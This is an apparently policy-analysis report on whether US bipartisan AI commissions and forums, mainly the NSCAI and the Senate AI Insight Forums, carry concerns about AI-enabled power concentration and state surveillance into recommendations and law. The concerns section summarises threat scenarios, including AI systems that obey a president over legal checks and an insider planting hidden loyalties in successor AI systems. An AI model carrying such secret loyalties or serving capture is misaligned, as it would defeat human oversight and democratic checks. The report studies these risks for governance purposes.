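# Bipartisan AI commissions and task forces: do concerns about concentrated power survive consensus?

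## What these bodies are, and what would count as a concern surviving one

The United States Congress often asks temporary bipartisan bodies to report on difficult subjects, including artificial intelligence. In 2018 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which reported in 2021. The Senate's AI Insight Forums followed in 2023, a task force of House members reported in December 2024, and in 2026 lawmakers and outside advocates proposed successors.

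Supporters value these bodies largely because a report signed by both parties is hard to dismiss as partisan. But both parties may not sign a report that raises concerns about "power concentration", which here means AI shifting control over decisions, force or information to a few people or organisations while the checks on them weaken. Those who stand to gain include presidents, agencies and large firms, whose cooperation a bipartisan body usually wants. It is therefore unclear whether such concerns reach the final reports and then the law. The House task force's report ends with a list of subjects its members had not fully explored, including law enforcement, the intelligence community, election integrity and competition policy.

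### Two legal forms

A statutory commission is a temporary body that Congress creates by an act, usually with outside members. The definition in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) also requires that the body advise or commemorate, that members of Congress choose at least some of its members, and that it report to Congress. By that definition, Congress created 174 commissions between 1989 and 2025. The count excludes working groups inside Congress, such as the House task force. That was a leadership task force, a group of sitting legislators whom party leaders convene without a statute.

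Party leaders normally choose a commission's members too. *Designing Congressional Commissions* (Straus 2022) illustrates the most common pattern with a nine-member commission on the abolition of the slave trade, for which the Speaker of the House picked three members and the other three party leaders picked two each. Sometimes the executive also appoints members. The president chose two of the eight members of the Commission on Wartime Contracting, after consulting the secretaries of defense and state, whose departments did much of the contracting. That arrangement is awkward for a body meant to examine executive power. The House task force had no executive appointees. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, launched it in February 2024 with 24 members, half from each party.

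Congress funds commissions by direct appropriation or from an agency's budget, and they cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million each. Most commissioners are unpaid, so much of the money goes to staff; the 9/11 Commission employed about 75 people. A leadership task force has no appropriation of its own. Its members draw their ordinary salaries and rely on their existing staff.

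Neither kind of body can usually force anyone to give evidence. Straus found only 12 commissions since 1989 with subpoena power. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is one of them, but the NSCAI, which Congress created in the same 2018 defence act, is not. Many commission statutes entitle the body to information from federal agencies but seldom provide a way to enforce its requests, so an agency could stay silent about its use of AI at little risk. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Table of Authorities of House and Senate Committees 118th Congress* (2023) lists subpoena power for the House's standing committees other than Rules and for its Intelligence Committee. The House task force, which party leaders put together during that Congress, was neither kind of committee, so it had to rely on evidence people gave voluntarily.

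The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 mostly determines whether the public can watch these bodies at work. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) explains that the act covers groups that the president or an agency establishes or controls and that include at least one person from outside the federal government. Such groups need a balanced membership and must meet in public. The U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) also requires advance notice, detailed minutes, and public access to transcripts, working papers and drafts, subject to the usual exemptions for government records. However, the president or an agency head may close all or part of a meeting on grounds set out in another statute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committee Meetings Often Closed, and More from CRS* reports that 71.1% of meetings in fiscal year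 2014 were closed.

The act doesn't cover a leadership task force, because nobody in the executive branch set it up or runs it. Congress can decide whether the act covers a statutory commission. It exempted a 2007 commission on weapons of mass destruction outright, and it has exempted others while still requiring public hearings. If the statute doesn't specify, Straus writes, coverage may depend on which branch appointed most of the members and which branch receives the report.

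Most commission statutes set no voting rule for approving a report, and a simple majority decides. A few require a larger majority. Congress allowed a commission on Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, to include only recommendations that 11 of its 17 members approved. Some statutes also guarantee that dissents or additional statements can appear with the main report. The commission on the 2008 financial crisis split six to four on party lines, as Just Security's *Investigating a Crisis* recounts. The September 11 commission was unanimous, although no rule required it to be.

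A consensus report is one issued in the name of all members, without published dissent. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024), a law firm's summary, calls the House report "consensus-driven". The task force had twelve members from each party, so neither party could have outvoted the other. According to Straus, a commission that needs wide support may produce fewer concrete recommendations and "more general statements that are less likely to generate wide dissent".

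### Why advocates want both parties' names on a warning

A proposal to limit what the executive may do with AI constrains whoever is president at the time, so the president's party will tend to hear it as an attack. The other party may lose interest once it wins the next election. Signatures from both parties address the first problem and perhaps the second. The Congressional Research Service says more generally that bipartisan findings are less open to charges of partisanship, and that commissioners who never face voters can more easily propose unpopular measures.

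Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds an argument specific to AI, that even very powerful people have reason to accept strong safeguards if they do not yet know who will end up in control of the technology. It argues that a broad consensus formed early would let them keep one another in check. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from a careers charity, similarly claims that people who are powerful today could lose out to their rivals. The argument weakens over time as it becomes clearer who will control the technology, because a leader who already commands the best systems has less to fear from a rival.

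However, a call for a commission doesn't always ask it to examine power. In October 2026, Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, urged Congress in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) to create a bipartisan AI commission and give it six months to produce its first report. Baird wanted the commission to answer four questions, about the government's role and capabilities, the responsibilities of developers and deployers, information sharing, and international alliances. None is about limits on the government's own use of AI.

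The Congressional Research Service reports that critics see commissions as a way for legislators to avoid blame, by taking credit for attending to a controversy without taking a position on it. Critics also complain that Congress can ignore what a commission produces.

### The four concerns

"Power concentration" is too broad to look for in a text, so this section splits it into four concerns that overlap but call for different remedies.

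**AI surveillance and enforcement by the state.** Suppose an agency runs software over camera footage, phone locations and tax files to list everyone who attended a protest, then picks some of them to investigate. Doing that by hand would take many investigators. Forethought expects AI systems inside government to make surveillance, censorship and the targeting of political opponents easier, even if the armed forces never use them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to social credit systems, which combine data from many sources to score and steer citizens' behaviour.

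**AI replacing officials who could refuse orders.** Rulers have always needed soldiers and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders. Forethought imagines a popular president who installs AI systems across the executive branch that prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign in protest, and the work carries on without them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which a dictator builds a police force and army of drones and robots that follow every order. The concern is the loss of a check on power, so it arises even without illegal surveillance and before anyone gives an order that officials would have refused.

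**Control of AI by a few firms.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* reported that five companies controlled the foundation models, the large general systems on which other products run. 80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical president who wants to block a merger that would put 60% of the computing power behind American AI systems under one company. A government council's economic models, which run on that company's technology, predict collapse if the merger fails, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped.

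How bad concentrated power would be is still debatable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentration alone is not enough to show that catastrophe would follow, and that spreading powerful systems widely raises the problem of who can monitor them.

**Capture of leading AI systems by a few officials or executives.** This danger comes from inside an organisation. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the director of a single national AI project replaces the human researchers with AI systems that obey only him, then has them build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system, including those the military buys. Competition between firms reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because an executive can still capture one firm's systems from within. A merged national project increases the risk. A commission can therefore add to the concern as well as overlook it,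 and Forethought notes that a congressional commission had already called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

### The five tests

A report can mention any of these concerns and change nothing. For example, someone could offer an invented recommendation, "agencies should use AI responsibly", as the answer to the first concern, state surveillance.

| Test | "Agencies should use AI responsibly" |
|---|---|
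| Does the text name the concern? | Barely. Agencies' use of AI is there; surveillance is not. |
| Does it concern American actors, and not only foreign governments? | Yes, if "agencies" means federal ones. |
| Does it lead to a specific duty? | No. Nobody could prove a breach of "responsibly". |
| Would it bind the executive? | No. "Should" leaves each agency to judge itself. |
| Is it in force as law? | No. A recommendation has no legal effect. |

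On a generous reading, the sentence passes two of the five tests, both for its subject matter. By contrast, Forethought proposes a rule that governments buy their military AI systems from more than one provider. This rule addresses the second and fourth concerns, and an auditor could check compliance by counting suppliers. It would bind the executive if Congress wrote it into an act addressed to the Pentagon, but until then it fails the last test, as any proposal does.

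The second test is needed because a text can describe AI surveillance at length and place all of it abroad. The fourth is separate from the third because a precise duty may fall on somebody else. For example, a law requiring AI companies to report their largest training runs would be specific and enforceable, but it would place no new limits on the police or the intelligence services. Any result on the fifth test needs a date because Congress can let a provision expire. Members may also refer a concern to another committee, an agency or a future Congress instead of recommending something. Referral can be sensible if the other body has the expertise or the subpoena power, but the concern still fails the third test unless the recipient has to do something by a set date.

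### When a concern is missing

A concern missing from the final report may never have been raised. If a witness asked for a warrant requirement and the report has none, the members dropped the idea or those who supported it lost the argument. If no witness asked for one, the explanation is in the mandate that Congress wrote or in the choice of whom to invite. The report reads the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing it with the body's mandate, membership, witnesses, written submissions and drafts.

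In April 2025, Forethought wrote that each of the risk factors in its paper depended on AI far more capable than the systems of that time. The NSCAI had finished four years earlier, so its silence about secretly loyal AI would be weak evidence of softening. Silence about police use of face recognition would be stronger evidence, because civil liberties groups were already arguing about it in public.

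The two legal forms also leave different records. Where the open-meeting law applies, an outsider can request minutes and drafts and may find when a sentence changed. A leadership task force does not have to release either, so an outsider has only the witness list, whatever the participants chose to publish, and the report itself.

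## The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2021

Congress created the NSCAI in the annual defence law for fiscal year 2019, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Its mandate was mostly to promote AI. Commissioners had to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defence. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that later sued the commission, one of the nine subjects Congress told them to review was the ethics of using AI in those fields. Commissioners could therefore propose limits on the government's own AI.

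The commission was due to close in October 2020, but Congress extended it by a year. Its members sent their final report to Congress and the president on March 1, 2021, after a unanimous vote (Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, 2021).

### The commissioners and their employers

The secretaries of defense and commerce appointed some of the commission's fifteen members, and the chairs and senior minority members of six congressional committees appointed the rest. Both parties therefore chose members, and so did the Pentagon, whose use of AI the commission was supposed to examine.

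Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. EPIC's December 2019 list of the other members includes the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services, the director of Microsoft's research labs and the head of AI at Google Cloud. All four companies sell computing services to the federal government. Another member ran In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that invests for the intelligence agencies. The rest came mostly from research institutes, universities and earlier government jobs. Nobody on the list worked for a civil liberties group, though Mignon Clyburn, a former communications regulator who was then a fellow at the Open Society Foundation, probably came closest.

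John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, objected to this balance in Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics After Defense Commission Releases Final* (2021). He accepted that industry deserved a voice, but he thought a commission advising on AI rules that would affect everyone also needed members who would argue for strong limits.

Little is public about how the commission handled conflicts of interest. Congress made the commissioners temporary federal employees and let them keep their day jobs. Schmidt filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form, according to records EPIC obtained. Ethics officials can learn from such a form what a member owns, but it doesn't settle whether someone who runs a cloud business should help decide how much AI the government buys.

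### EPIC's lawsuit

In its first year the commission held dozens of meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all in private. EPIC asked the Pentagon for records and access in February 2019, asked the commission in September, and sued later that month. It relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records an agency already holds, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which sets rules on open meetings.

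EPIC lost its first motion, for an emergency order, but in December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The commission began releasing records the next month. The government then argued that a body covered by that act could not also be covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings. It also argued that the commissioners were all permanent part-time federal employees, and that the open-meetings law exempts committees made up entirely of such employees.

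McFadden rejected both arguments in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He saw no conflict between a duty to release old records on request and a duty to publish new ones. He also found that the commissioners were neither permanent employees, because their jobs would end with the commission, nor part-time ones, because they met irregularly. He ordered the commission to give notice of its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. The two sides settled the rest of the case in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

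The order had a limited effect. NSCAI reported holding five public plenary sessions, with about 15 hours of deliberation in total. The final report has 751 pages, so most of the drafting and bargaining must have happened outside those sessions.

The released records run to thousands of pages. One internal paper on China called the consequences of the country's AI surveillance "draconian", but also described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for AI. EPIC, the commission's opponent in court, chose that example, and a working paper does not represent the commission's position. But EPIC also points out that an earlier commission report to Congress called for greater "government access to data on Americans".

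### What chapter 8 proposed

The final report deals with privacy, civil liberties and civil rights in its eighth chapter, which covers the intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the FBI. *Upholding Democratic Values*, the commission's summary of that chapter, describes how software could combine scattered data into a revealing picture of a person's movements and habits. It also says that face recognition and similar police tools might be outpacing the rules for their use. These passages raise the first of the four concerns, state surveillance, as a problem within the United States.

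NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) gives the fullest account of the remedies, and two law firms summarised the final versions.

The commission recommended that Congress require agencies to conduct risk and impact assessments of how AI systems affect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Agencies would assess each new qualifying system that involves "U.S. persons" (broadly, citizens and permanent residents) and reassess it whenever they significantly updated it. The commission wanted the president to act if Congress did not, according to Wiley Rein's *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021). Davisson told Nextgov that the assessment requirement was among the most important reforms in the report.

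Federal law already requires agencies to publish notices about the databases they keep on people and to assess the privacy effects of new systems. The commission wanted DHS and the FBI to explain in these documents what role AI plays in a system before they deploy it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found in 2020 that customs officials' notices about face recognition at airports were not always current or on display.

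Each agency would test its systems for privacy and fairness, reduce the risks it found, and record any it decided to accept. An office or team inside the agency would review each system before deployment and keep checking it afterwards.

National laboratories or other federally funded research centres would test AI systems that could affect U.S. persons. In the draft, this testing was mandatory for high-stakes systems and voluntary for the rest, and another organisation would decide which systems were high-stakes. The testers would be independent of the agency that wanted the system but would still depend on federal funding.

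**Redress.** The commission accepted that AI systems will make mistakes, and its examples were a wrongly refused visa, a wrongful place on a no-fly list and a wrongful arrest. It proposed that DHS and the FBI check whether people learn that AI contributed to a decision about them and whether anyone can trace how the system reached its result. It also proposed that the attorney general issue guidance for cases in which the use of AI could help deprive someone of life or liberty.

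The commission proposed that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a bipartisan federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, should see AI systems before agencies used them and get more technical staff. It also proposed making the privacy and civil rights offices inside the Department of Homeland Security integral to approving the purchase and use of AI.

A new task force would look for gaps in the law and recommend legislation, for example on biometric identification and on how the government buys AI.

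Most of these remedies depend on the agencies that they are meant to restrain:

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Could the executive decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and impact assessments | Congress, or the president if Congress did not | Not once Congress had passed a law |
| Better privacy notices | DHS and the FBI | Yes, beyond what existing law requires |
| Internal review | Intelligence agencies, DHS and the FBI | Yes, and each agency would judge which risks to accept |
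| Outside testing | Agencies, with another body setting the threshold | Yes, unless Congress made it compulsory |
| Redress and due process guidance | DHS, the FBI and the attorney general | Yes |
| Larger role for PCLOB | Congress for money, agencies for access | Yes, by withholding access, unless a law compelled it |
| Stronger DHS privacy and civil rights offices | DHS or Congress | Yes, until Congress legislated |
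| Task force on legal gaps | The president or Congress | The president could decline to create one, and nobody would have to follow its advice |

The first row is the only one in which the commission clearly asked Congress to impose a duty on the security agencies. That duty is only to study and report, so an agency could honestly report that its system endangers free assembly and still deploy it.

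Another reason PCLOB is a weak point is that presidents can remove its members. Removals in January 2025 left the board without a quorum, so an agency would have had no functioning board to show its systems to.

### From the January draft to the final text

Chapter 8's proposal on assessments was tougher in the March report than in the January draft, so bargaining over the final text does not appear to have softened that part of the chapter. The draft would have required only DHS and the FBI to publish civil liberties reports on their AI systems. The final proposal also covered the intelligence agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation, and Enhanced Protection* (2021), and it added presidential action as a fallback.

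The other changes are small. The final version calls for the president or Congress, rather than "the government", to create the task force. The draft had PCLOB overseeing AI "for national security", while Wiley Rein's summary of the final text refers to counterterrorism. The narrower wording may only reflect the board's existing legal remit.

In both versions the commissioners declined to "draw all of the lines" between acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI. Neither version proposes that Congress prohibit any use of AI by police or intelligence agencies. EPIC had asked the commission for binding limits in 2020, before the January draft. The two texts don't show whether the members debated and rejected such limits or never seriously considered them.

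Agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers, and it is disputed whether they should need a warrant to buy data that they could not otherwise collect without one. In a footnote in both versions, the commissioners wrote that Congress and the courts would need to assess whether existing legal limits were adequate, but they set no deadline.

### More AI for the same agencies

In other chapters, the commission recommended that the government use much more AI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it recommended that intelligence agencies adopt AI in all aspects of their work, from collection to analysis. VentureBeat reports that it wanted these agencies to seek to fully automate many tasks by 2030. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to be ready for AI by 2025, a White House council under the vice president to direct technology policy, and up to $40 billion a year in federal spending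 on AI research.

In the draft's introduction, the commissioners wrote that perhaps no national security function was better suited to AI than intelligence. They thought the most urgent reason to hurry might be that machines could connect the clues to the next terrorist attack when human analysts could not. Chapter 8 extends the case to domestic work. It describes AI tools as promising for screening travellers at the border and identifying domestic terrorism plots, and says the agencies' ability to use such tools "must be preserved".

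A faster rollout needs more oversight, and there were signs that oversight was already behind. According to EPIC, the intelligence community's inspector general warned in May 2019 that there was "little indication" that investment in overseeing AI was a high priority. The commission addressed that problem in chapter 8, but most of its safeguards lacked the dates and large budgets that came with its adoption targets.

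Automating intelligence work also raises the second concern, that AI could replace officials who might refuse orders. An analyst who thinks a search is illegal can object or go to an inspector general, and a system that runs the search automatically may do neither. Chapter 8 discusses how to divide work between people and machines, but in terms of accuracy and explaining how a system reached its result. The report comes closest to a safeguard in its chapters on warfare, where the commission asked the government to affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. That would keep a person in one very important decision, but it doesn't cover the far more numerous ordinary decisions on which a government depends.

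The commissioners worried about a few firms controlling AI. In the draft they wrote that the cost of computing power and data was concentrating AI in fewer places and moving research from universities to companies. Schmidt told Congress that the country needed public research infrastructure "so more than the top five companies have the resources to innovate". The remedy is public money for computing, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell. It would help universities and start-ups but would not restrict the largest firms.

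### Abroad and at home

The commission used harsher language about AI in China than about AI in the United States. In NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Schmidt and Work called China's domestic use of AI "a chilling precedent" and described AI there as a tool of "repression and surveillance". In the same passage, the danger they named for the United States was that technology could "fuel extremism at home". Chapter 8 addresses American agencies more directly, but in milder terms. The commission wrote there that AI in their hands "raises a number of concerns and difficult questions", and that it was "confident that the American system" could adapt.

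Some of this difference is justified. The United States has independent courts, a free press and elections, and the commission was right that these constrain agencies in ways that have no equivalent in China. But the commission's confidence rests on rules that it described as possibly out of date. Defense One (2021) pointed out that the country had no national privacy law when the report appeared. The commission also did not consider what would happen if a future administration weakened the oversight bodies on which its proposals rely.

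### EPIC's verdict and the commission's case

EPIC welcomed much of the report. Its *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) listed the assessments, the new standards for privacy notices, independent auditing and the larger role for PCLOB as key safeguards. But EPIC objected that the commission had proposed no substantive limits for Congress to enact. It had warned that without such limits the technology would soon outpace the law, and that the commission could not "simply kick the can down the road".

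Davisson told Nextgov that recommending legal limits was part of the commission's own job, and that it had passed the work "down to the next advisory body".

The commission's defence begins with its members' belief that agencies needed AI to protect the country, and that Americans would reject it unless they had good reason to think the government was respecting their rights. Safeguards, in their view, would therefore help adoption. Schmidt told Congress that the United States had to offer a "democratic model" in answer to digital authoritarianism. The commissioners also argued that the right rules differ between foreign intelligence, border control and policing, and that experts had not yet agreed on technical ways to protect privacy and fairness. A specialist task force might design better rules than a fifteen-member commission focused mainly on competition with China. An opinion article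 in The Hill supported the idea and proposed that the task force consider independent oversight of AI across the government.

These arguments justify some delay, but they are less convincing as a reason to propose no limits at all. The commission could have recommended a temporary rule, such as a warrant requirement for face recognition searches, to last until the task force reported. It could also have proposed a date after which certain uses would stop unless Congress approved them. Another weakness is that the trust argument protects rights only to the extent that the public notices violations. Much intelligence work is secret, so an agency could violate rights and still keep the public's trust.

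### What Congress enacted

The House task force later counted 543 recommendations by the commission and found that more than 100 of the legislative ones had been implemented. These totals cover subjects from microchips to the training of civil servants, so they are poor evidence about civil liberties.

The NDAA, which Congress passes every year, gave the commission a good way to get its proposals into law. Congress adopted some of its earlier proposals in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, before the final report came out. The commissioners planned to spend the six months after the report working to get more into the next one, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. The NDAA suits proposals about the Pentagon because the armed services committees write it. Rules for the FBI are harder to attach because they normally belong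 to the judiciary committees.

The clearest civil liberties result is the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2023. It has three main provisions on the subject:

- DHS must have policies for buying and using AI that give full consideration to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The department's privacy and civil rights officers must take part in writing them.
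- The White House budget office must consider the commission's recommended practices for responsible AI when it writes guidance for agencies.
- Agencies must keep inventories of their uses of AI for five years and publish what they can, leaving out sensitive law enforcement and national security information.

The DHS provision follows chapter 8 closely but is weaker. The commission wanted the two officers to help approve AI systems, while the act has them help draft the policy. The inventories serve the commission's aim of transparency, but a list of systems doesn't show whether those systems are lawful or accurate.

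The act also exempts the intelligence community from all of these provisions, so they do not apply to many of the agencies for which the commission wrote chapter 8. The act does not contain the mandatory assessments, the outside testing, the early access for PCLOB or the task force on legal gaps. Legislators were still working on assessments in the 118th Congress (2023–2024), when a Senate bill that did not become law would have defined an AI "impact assessment".

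Presidents have filled part of the gap with their own rules. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to assess "high-impact" uses of AI, but it left out national security systems and allowed officials to grant waivers. An administration can withdraw such rules without asking Congress, and this may already have happened for the security agencies. According to a guide for government contractors by the vendor Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, replaced an earlier one whose civil liberties mandates are no longer in force. The guide is weak evidence of what the new memorandum requires. Still, in congressional testimony, Guariglia (2026) also questioned whether the intelligence agencies and the military were meeting their civil liberties obligations as they rushed to deploy AI.

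### The NSCAI by the five tests

State surveillance fares best of the concerns about concentrated power. The commission named it, applied it to American agencies and proposed specific duties, one of which would have bound the executive by statute. On the fifth test, only parts of the proposals are in force in December 2026: the DHS policies, the duty to consider the commission's practices, and the inventories, which run until about the start of 2028. None of these prohibits any use of AI or applies to the intelligence agencies.

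The concern about a few firms passes the first two tests but fails the third, because the commission proposed public computing resources but no obligations for the firms. The second concern, about an official's power to refuse an order, fails the first test because Chapter 8 does not treat that power as worth protecting. The recommendation on nuclear weapons is the exception. The chapter also has no proposal to prevent a few insiders from capturing leading AI systems. Such capture was a remote prospect in 2021, so this omission is the least surprising of the four results.

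## The Senate AI Insight Forums and the 2024 roadmap

No statute established the Senate's main inquiry into AI. In June 2023 Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, said that committee hearings were not enough and promised a series of AI Insight Forums. He ran them with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They held nine forums between September 13 and December 6, 2023, heard more than 150 experts, and on May 15, 2024 published a 31-page roadmap for legislation, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*.

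The senators held every forum in private, and the open-meetings law that EPIC had used against the NSCAI does not cover a group of sitting senators. Lawfare notes that Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, questioned whether the process was open enough. The senators did publish most participants' written statements, so outsiders can compare what guests asked for with the roadmap. However, the roadmap's appendix has no links to statements from the first forum, whose guests included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates.

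### The guests

Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, counted 108 attendees at the first six forums, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The civil society category includes labour unions and think tanks as different as the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation, so the count is a poor guide to how many guests wanted limits on state power.

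Five people appear twice in the roadmap's attendee lists: Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI; Ylli Bajraktari, who ran a policy organisation that Schmidt founded; Alex Karp of the defence contractor Palantir; Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association; and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions.

In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) described the guests at the elections forum as "balanced and bipartisan", and they did range from civil rights lawyers to libertarians. The national security forum on December 6 was much less balanced. Eight of its 21 guests came from companies that sell to the military or the intelligence agencies, such as Palantir, Anduril and Booz Allen Hamilton. Most of the others were former officers, former officials or think tank analysts, and one led an engineers' union. Only two came from civil liberties groups: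 Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice.

Schumer mentioned China eight times in his opening remarks of about 450 words, then asked Schmidt the first few questions. Miller, who interviewed participants, reports that they spent little time on whether the government should buy more military AI or on the dangers of doing so. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, told Miller that nobody had proposed adopting AI carelessly and that the discussion was about how to expand its use responsibly and quickly.

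### Money and referrals

The senators' largest request in the roadmap was for federal spending on AI innovation outside defence to reach "at least $32 billion per year" as soon as possible. Critics often quoted this annual target as a single sum. The figure comes from the NSCAI, which proposed $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026 onwards. According to the senators, everyone at the second forum, on innovation, supported at least those amounts. The senators also wanted emergency funding to close the gap between current spending and the target, and more money for military AI, for which they gave no figure.

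On most other subjects, they referred a task to "the relevant committees" without a deadline, usually encouraging them to "consider" legislation or "explore" a question.

The senators were sometimes more exact. They cited six bills by number, including one to fund shared computing for researchers, one to measure how automation affects jobs, and one to let small businesses spend federally backed loans on cloud software. As the roadmap describes them, none of the six would limit what an agency may do with AI.

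### What happened to the civil liberties requests

Toomey and Patel objected to the same gap in the rules. The Advancing American AI Act exempts the intelligence agencies, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 left out "national security systems", a category that covers all intelligence activities and classified systems. The White House budget office was then drafting safeguards for the rest of the government. Its draft would require agencies to assess any AI system that could affect people's rights before using it, reduce the risks, and list the system in a public inventory.

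Toomey (2023), in *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, called this a "two-tiered approach" and argued that security agencies use AI in some of the ways most likely to harm people. His examples included the Automated Targeting System at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which uses secret rules to judge whether a traveller is a threat. Travellers it flags may face long detentions at the border or unexplained visa refusals, and the public has no data on how reliable the system is.

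Patel (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, described a DHS intelligence office that compiled dossiers on racial justice protesters in 2020, partly from social media. The office also used a tool that is said to infer people's sentiments from their posts and map their friends and family. According to Patel, a later review by the department's own lawyers documented pressure to produce intelligence that would support the Trump administration's political messaging. This is about as close as American practice comes to the feared case of a government using automated surveillance against its critics.

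In their statements, the two groups mostly wanted existing or planned rules to cover more agencies, and neither asked for a ban on any use of AI.

| Request | Who made it | What the roadmap contains |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the planned safeguards to intelligence, defence and homeland security agencies, with narrow exceptions | Both | Nothing on the exemptions. A general line that AI "should not directly or inadvertently infringe on constitutional rights" |
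| Adopt the NSCAI's risk assessments and fuller privacy notices | ACLU | Neither. A line that the government "must ensure appropriate testing and evaluation" of AI it buys, and support for buying tested systems faster |
| Publish a declassified version of a review of AI at the National Security Agency | ACLU | Nothing |
| Extend the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's remit beyond counterterrorism, or create a new oversight body for AI | Brennan Center | Nothing. A request that the executive send Congress regular updates on its AI work |
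| Pass a privacy law that also covers data agencies get from third parties | Brennan Center | Support for "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" that deals with consumer rights and data brokers; nothing on agencies as the brokers' customers |
| Report more to the public about national security systems | Brennan Center | Nothing |
| Make DHS, the FBI and similar agencies review how people can challenge decisions, taking account of AI | Brennan Center | Nothing on challenges. A suggestion that committees explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary" |

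The privacy law is the closest match to Patel's statement, but it omits the part about government. The statement may have had little influence on it, because guests at the separate privacy forum had largely agreed that AI legislation needed privacy rules.

The word "surveillance" appears twice in the roadmap, both times in an item on digital trade, where the senators accuse Russia and China of promoting it. They did not mention face recognition, although they had invited the chief executive of Clearview AI, a face recognition company whose tools the FBI uses, to their forum on high-impact uses. On policing, they moved in the opposite direction from the two groups. They asked committees to write legislation to "expand the use of modern data analytics" by the Justice Department, DHS and other law enforcement agencies against drug trafficking, and attached no safeguards.

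The senators' summary of the national security forum has the same gap. It records agreement that the United States must stay ahead of its adversaries and that the Pentagon needs enough access to AI, but omits the civil liberties objections.

The senators therefore had the requests in writing but left them out. Their reasons are less clear. The two Republicans may not have wanted to endorse safeguards from a Democratic president. But that reason would not apply to the NSCAI's risk assessments, which the bipartisan commission had approved unanimously. The senators cited the commission for their spending target and its advice on bioweapons, but left out its advice on civil liberties.

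The roadmap reflected more of what other guests at the same forum raised. Flournoy recalled a long discussion of recruiting technical staff and speeding up security clearances, and both subjects are in the roadmap. Tseng (2023), president of the defence company Shield AI, asked in *Brandon Tseng’s statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum* for "appropriate regulatory waivers" for national security AI, along with stable funding and contracting reform. The senators proposed no waivers, but they supported more defence money and left the existing exemptions in place.

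The union leader, Matthew Biggs, argued that people should take part in every national security decision and that the government should keep its core functions in-house. The senators suggested only that committees evaluate whether "some high impact tasks" need a person involved at certain stages. They went slightly further on weapons, asking committees to assess whether parts of the Pentagon's policy on fully autonomous weapons should become law.

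### The ban on social scoring

One proposal could directly limit state power. The senators encouraged committees to "consider legislation to ban the use of AI for social scoring". Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them accordingly. The senators contrasted American freedom with the Chinese Communist Party's "widespread use of such a system". They also asked committees to review whether other uses of AI should be banned or tightly limited.

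They did not define social scoring or say whether the ban would apply to agencies, companies or both. The definition matters because American agencies already rate people. Toomey described DHS tools that analyse social media posts and assign "risk scores", and at least some of the department's social media tools examine citizens and permanent residents. A ban on a single national score of the kind people associate with China would not affect these tools, but a ban on any automated rating that leads officials to search people or refuse them benefits might stop some of them.

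European legislators had already needed to define social scoring. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act two months before the roadmap appeared. The Act bans social scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

Using China as the example probably helped the two parties agree, since neither defends its system. But it also made it easy to support the ban without asking what the ban would mean for DHS.

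### Market power and elections

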